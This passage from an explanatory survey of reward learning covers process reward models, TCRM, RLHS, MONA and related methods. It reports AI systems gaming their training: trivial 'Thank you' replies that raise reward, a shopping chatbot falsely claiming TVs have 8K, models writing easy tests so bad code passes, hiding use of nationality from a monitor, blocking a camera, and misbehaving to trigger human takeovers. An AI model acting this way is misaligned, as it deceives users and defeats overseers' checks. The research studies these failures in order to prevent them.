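Step scores alone therefore did about as well as checking final answers, and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. The combined method's lead is less certain than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from a single benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, step scores alone averaged 45.4 and the combination averaged 46.0. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate noisy results.

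Using the minimum delayed reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task, but did not prevent it. At step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." Its reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment without answer checks. The reward model reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you" before it can process whatever follows. The reply contains no mistake, and a model could still solve the problem after it, so only a check of the finished answer can show that it didn't. Answer checks can also fail. In another run that combined both rewards, training collapsed within five updates after the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct.

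In 2026, the contrast between the sum and the minimum is still the most useful part of these results, but the reward model is no longer among the best. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. That score was reported as a record at the time, but a comparison from April 2026 lists 73.5 for another 7-billion-parameter model. Reward hacking is still a concern. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes process reward models as open to gaming because they predict whether a step is good instead of checking it, and cites newer work that trains them with formal verification tools.

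### What a reward model predicts halfway through an answer

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) asks whether step-level scores are possible without step labels. A reward model can produce a score after every token, but standard training on comparisons uses only the score after the last token. Nikulkov cut pairs of answers in half and tested whether the model could identify which half came from the preferred answer. Standard reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So despite the paper's title, a standard reward model is a poor value function for unfinished answers.

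Training can change what a score on part of an answer measures. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome reward model to predict after *every* token whether the solution would turn out correct. The best prediction after any token is the share of solutions with the same beginning that are correct, which is a value.

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), does something similar for comparisons. If r_k is the model's score after token k, TCRM adds two penalties to the usual loss:

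lookahead penalty = Σ (r_k − final score)²

smoothness penalty = Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})²

The two standard ways to learn a value function are from the final result and from the next prediction. In both, training treats the later score as fixed and moves only the earlier one towards it. If half the answers with a certain beginning end with a score of 4 and half with 0, the lookahead penalty is smallest when the score given to that beginning is 2.

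Nikulkov trained models on about 72,000 comparisons. The table gives their accuracy on whole answers and on first halves, along with that of reward models trained with a loss like DPO's:

| Starting model | Standard, whole / half | TCRM, whole / half | DPO-style, whole / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 84.2% / 63.5% | 78.2% / 73.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 90.4% / 74.3% | 83.0% / 77.8% |
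| Qwen3, 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 93.6% / 88.9% | 82.6% / 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 92.5% / 84.7% | 84.4% / 79.8% |

TCRM made the scores on partial answers informative with almost no loss of accuracy on whole answers, but the penalties have to be weak. In one test with only the lookahead penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on whole answers from 92.7% to 72.8%.

The scores are not exact values. When TCRM gives a high score partway through, the final score tends to be even higher, so these early predictions are too low. The predictions also depend on future text resembling the training data, but a policy changes as it learns. On ProcessBench, a TCRM model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9, while the best models trained on step labels scored 73.5 and 78.3. A TCRM model trained on general comparisons scored 23.7. Outcome labels can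 provide some information about steps, but they don't yet replace step labels for finding mistakes.

Because TCRM's scores estimate values, adding them up as rewards would encourage padding. Nikulkov instead used them in place of the value model in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares rewards with predicted values to estimate advantages. Using one unchanged TCRM model as both the reward model and the value model cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the results scored similarly to the ordinary method's on a separate reward model. A version with a small trainable addition saved as much memory but no time. When another language model judged this version against the ordinary method, it won 33.7% of the time and the ordinary method won 34.3%.

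### Does DPO learn token-level values?

The good results of the DPO-style models on half-answers fit an earlier theoretical claim. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a separate action and show that DPO's loss still applies. If π* is the best policy under DPO's penalised objective and V* is the highest value that objective can reach from a given point, then for each token

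β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. The right side is an optimal advantage for the reward r. If only the last token earns a reward, every earlier token's score is just the change in V*. A filler token that leaves the prospects unchanged therefore scores 0. Over a whole answer, the scores add up to the total reward minus V* at the prompt, as in DPO's original derivation.

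The paper's title refers to Q* because the raw numbers a language model computes for possible next tokens can serve as action values. But adding the same amount to all of them leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so DPO can't learn the absolute level of Q*, only how much better one token is than another at the same point. "Token-level advantages" would describe this more precisely.

Judgements of whole answers can, in principle, be used to learn about single tokens. Unlimited comparisons would reveal the differences in reward between all possible answers. Those differences determine how often the best policy gives each answer, and hence the probability of every token. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so experiments are needed to find out how closely DPO's token scores match true advantages.

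Rafailov and colleagues offered mostly qualitative evidence. They took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave low scores to the altered words and scored the rest similarly in both versions. They also found that using a beam of five to search for high-probability answers improved the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, as expected if the probabilities contained information about value. With wider beams, the answers grew much longer and the win rate fell.

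Nikulkov's comparison is a broader test. If only the last token earns a reward, the sum of DPO's token scores up to the middle of an answer equals V* there minus V* at the prompt, so these sums can rank two half-answers to the same prompt. The DPO-style models ranked 74 to 80% of pairs correctly, far more than standard reward models did, which supports the claim that DPO learns something about the value of unfinished answers. However, they were worse at judging whole answers and improved little with size. On half-answers, TCRM was behind them at 0.6 billion parameters but about ten percentage points ahead at 32 billion.

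## How can the evaluation and the training target be made to agree?

When people's scores measure something other than what the algorithm assumes, researchers have tried changing the question people answer, when they answer it, the algorithm that uses their answers, or the algorithm's model of the person.

### Teaching people what to compare

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries to make people's choices fit the return model or the regret model, rather than looking for a formula that fits their choices. It reports three experiments using the delivery-van game from the 2022 study. In the first, the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret, but nobody told participants to use the number. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these quantities and corrected their practice answers. The third changed only the question, from "Which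 path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgements by return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgements by regret.

The table gives the share of choices that favoured the clip with the higher return or the lower regret, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with return | Match with regret |
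|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the number works, but it requires knowing the reward function, which is what the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training is practical, though it roughly doubled the length of a session. People trained on regret did not apply it in a new game, and they found it harder to concentrate than people trained on return. Rewording the question takes no extra effort, but it had a significant effect only for return. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question about decision-making didn't improve the match with regret either. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first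 wording experiment for failing comprehension or attention tests.

In every group without an intervention, regret matched more choices than return did. This supports the earlier evidence for regret, but it also left the interventions less room to improve the match.

A better match usually led to a better learned reward function, but an algorithm that assumed people judge by return often learned poor policies from people trained to do so. Few of the randomly chosen clips ended early, so the comparisons still didn't determine the constant in the reward. Adding 50 simulated comparisons that included endings improved the results. Training people to judge the way the algorithm assumes therefore doesn't help if the clips lack the necessary information.

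One objection is that training teaches people to express something other than their own judgement. The researchers reply that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People taught regret averaged 6.3 and those taught return averaged 4.2, so the second group must often have chosen a clip they did not think was better. This does no harm if the algorithm treats the answer as a report of which clip has earned more so far. But the participants had learned what every event in the game was worth, so they did not have to draw on their own values. Someone judging a household robot has not been told what each event is worth, and the designer's rule might replace the opinion the designer wanted to collect.

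Asking both questions would reduce that risk. In the paper's example, an algorithm learns from return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Rating the outcome instead of the forecast

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, because the user hasn't yet acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a system can raise such a rating by improving the outcome or by making the user expect a better one.

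One study looked at chatbots that advise shoppers. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase is worth 1. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it instead makes the customer 90% sure that a television at the best price has 8K, the customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the purchase is worth −1. An algorithm that trains on the customer's forecast will favour the false claim. One of the trained chatbots did tell a customer that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

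RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) adds a step before the rating. After a simulated customer decides what to buy, a second model checks whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator uses the result to judge the conversation. The second model isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about the product. An inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the chatbot can't exploit them.

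Training a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value to the customer was −0.71. Training it on ratings given after simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the value to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the value was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on a Llama 3 model. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

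| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Value to the customer | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A test based on immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good, which is strong evidence that such ratings can hide a large difference in value. The evidence for training on people's hindsight is weaker, because a language model playing the customer supplied all the training feedback.

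The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, Liang and colleagues show that the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, and the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A shop can check one feature of one product, but career advice would need a much longer and less certain simulation.

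### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give nearly the opposite advice, which is to keep observed outcomes out of the evaluation. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer estimates how much each action improves the system's future prospects, and the system maximises

training score = immediate reward + approval

for the current step only, as if γ were 0. With exact approval of γV*(s′) − V*(s), the training score in the two-state corridor is the optimal advantage: 0 for *forward* in s1 and −0.9 for *back*. As in TAMER, the person supplies all the foresight. The purpose is new, however. MONA is meant to prevent a system from using one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one.

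In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the model no credit for writing tests that made the next step easier. The measured reward was lower, but the programs were better. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to write incorrect programs so that training had something to improve.

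Another experiment asked a model to summarise loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide from the summary alone. The data made nationality useful for the decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, nationality came to influence the decisions even though a monitor penalised any mention of it, but with MONA it did not.

The third experiment used a small grid with two blocks, where pushing a block into a hole earned a reward of 1. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Systems that planned many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks. A system that maximised one step at a time, with approval based on a well-behaved policy, pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval noisy, this system became less reliable, but one with a somewhat longer planning horizon could still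 solve the task without cheating.

MONA's drawback is that the system can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't help when a single action, such as a flattering answer, earns undeserved approval. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

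They also tested approval based on outcomes. After the model summarised a loan application, a fixed copy of it made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval. The model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. They therefore regard hindsight feedback, including RLHS, as the riskier choice for future systems.

Whether it is better to score the observed outcome or an overseer's forecast depends on whether the system can tamper with the outcome the evaluator sees. A shopping chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so revealing the resolution removes an opportunity to deceive. A system that writes its own tests or can block a camera controls the evidence, so an overseer's forecast is safer. But with a forecast, the system can still mislead the overseer about a single action, which is the problem RLHS addresses.

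### Turning a correction into a value

A person who takes over the controls tells the algorithm that the system's action was bad and the person's was better. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write both judgements directly into the action values, Q. Training pushes Q towards +1 for the human action and towards −1 for the action it replaced. For all recorded steps, it also pulls Q(s,a) towards γ times the highest Q in the next state, with no reward added. This spreads the values backwards to states where nobody intervened.

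The researchers first considered treating corrections as rewards. They could not give the replaced action a reward of −1, because the system never carried it out and the state that would have followed was unknown. So they tried a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The system learned to behave badly all the time, because this made the person take over and earned more reward. Writing the correction into Q removes most of this incentive by giving the bad action a value of −1. In principle some of the incentive remains, because part of the +1 carries back to the steps that lead to an intervention.

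In a driving simulator, the system reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, 37% of which were under human control. The best of three other methods that learn from interventions succeeded in 47% of drives, and the system without the backward spread of values succeeded in 22%. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm the system is built on, succeeded in 70% after a million steps with a programmed reward. Peng and colleagues report the best version from each run, and they repeated the experiments with people fewer times than the automatic ones.

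The method requires someone who can do the task well and watch the whole time. Bad demonstrations damage learning, and the method doesn't apply to tasks that people can't demonstrate.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses advantages instead. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot-control model with an extra yes-or-no input that indicates whether an action has a high advantage. The company trains a value function alongside the model. In such a system, a designer can mark every human correction as "yes" without asking the person for a score. This assumes the correction was better than what the robot usually does, so the robot would also learn to imitate a clumsy correction. The mark can also become outdated, like the stored praise in Deep COACH.

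### A formula for each kind of feedback

The last remedy leaves people's behaviour alone and models how it arises. In reward-rational choice, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020, every piece of feedback counts as a choice from a set of options. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, set out the formulas. Each option stands for some behaviour with a total reward r, and the person picks it with a probability proportional to

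exp(β r)

With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β the person nearly always picks the best option. The kinds of feedback differ in what the options are:

| Feedback | What the person chose | What the person could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The preferred run | The other run |
| Correction | The corrected run | The original run |
| Emergency stop | The robot staying where it stopped | The original run |
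| Demonstration | The action shown | Any other action in that state |

For demonstrations, the action value Q replaces r, so with β = 1 a person in s1 of the corridor would demonstrate *forward* 71% of the time, as in the regret model. The algorithm searches for one reward function that makes all the feedback probable, so it can learn from both a comparison and an emergency stop without assuming that they measure the same thing. The earlier model of trainers who stay silent similarly gives silence its own probability.

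Larian and colleagues calculated how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed them most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, and comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves more than one possible reward function. They assumed the feedback had no errors, so their results don't show which kind is most useful from real people.

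If the formula for a person's behaviour is wrong, the algorithm can assign a high probability to the wrong reward. Suppose continuing is either worse than stopping by 2 or better by 2. An emergency stop multiplies the odds in favour of "worse" by e^(2β), which is about 7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 5. If the designer has set β to 5 and someone presses the stop button by accident, the algorithm will need a great deal of other evidence to correct the mistake.

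A wrong β matters even without accidents when the algorithm combines several kinds of feedback. Suppose 73% of people prefer a run in which the robot doesn't scrape the floor. With β = 1, this means that a scrape lowers the reward by 1. An algorithm that uses β = 5 for comparisons will infer that it lowers the reward by only 0.2. If demonstrations, with the correct β, show that each second of delay lowers the reward by 0.5, the robot will scrape the floor to save a second, although people would prefer it to wait. If comparisons were the only feedback, the same error would divide every reward by five and leave the best policy unchanged.

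A mismatch between how people judge behavior and how an algorithm assumes they judge it can occasionally help. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, an algorithm that assumed people judge by return learned better policies from people trained to judge by regret than from people trained to judge by return. The researchers suspect that the algorithm had learned an advantage function, which is still safe to use as a reward, but they did not test this explanation.

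### Checks before training

A designer can find many mismatches before full-scale training. The easiest check is to show each person some of the same items twice without announcing it, then compare the two sets of scores by their average and their correlation. If someone scores three items 4, 6 and 8 the first time and 6, 8 and 10 the second, the correlation is 1 but the average has risen by 2. That person's standard has drifted while the ranking has stayed the same. The drift affects an algorithm that uses a fixed threshold between good and bad, but not one that compares only scores from the same session. A low correlation means that the scores are noisy and the designer needs more of them. Fifty repeated items give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.68.

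To find out whether people score relative to recent behaviour, the designer can repeat the virtual-dog experiment on the real task, with one group that has just watched the learner do badly and another that has watched it do well. The result narrows down the training target:

| Score for the identical action | Targets it fits |
|---|---|
| Higher after bad behaviour | Advantage over the current policy |
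| The same in both groups | One-step reward, Q*, A* or policy label |
| Higher after good behaviour | Action value under the current policy |

The first result could also arise because almost anything looks better after something worse. To test this, a third group could watch a *different* learner do badly before seeing the same action. If this group also gives higher scores, people are reacting to the contrast rather than to the learner's usual level.

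A designer can test whether the algorithm depends on where people put zero without collecting new feedback. The designer adds a point to every recorded score and retrains, then subtracts a point from the original scores and retrains again. If the behaviour changes, the algorithm depends on the zero. In the corridor, with scores of 8 and 3, subtracting 5 leaves pacing slightly ahead of finishing, but subtracting 6 makes pacing worth −3.7 and finishing worth 3.8. If one point reverses the result, the designer should fix the zero with examples of endings, turn the task into one that never ends, or stop adding up the scores.

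A direct search for profitable loops is still worthwhile, because a coding that withstands a small shift can still reward endless behaviour. In a small task, the designer can calculate the best policy for the learned scores and check whether it ever finishes. In a large one, the designer can train a system on the learned scores for longer than planned and look at the runs with the highest totals. For a language model with step scores, the designer only has to insert a few restatements into a good solution and see whether the total rises. But the designer can't use recorded scores to find a loop that depends on the trainer's reactions, like the one in which bad driving earned a reward by making a person take over, and has to watch the system learn from a real trainer instead.
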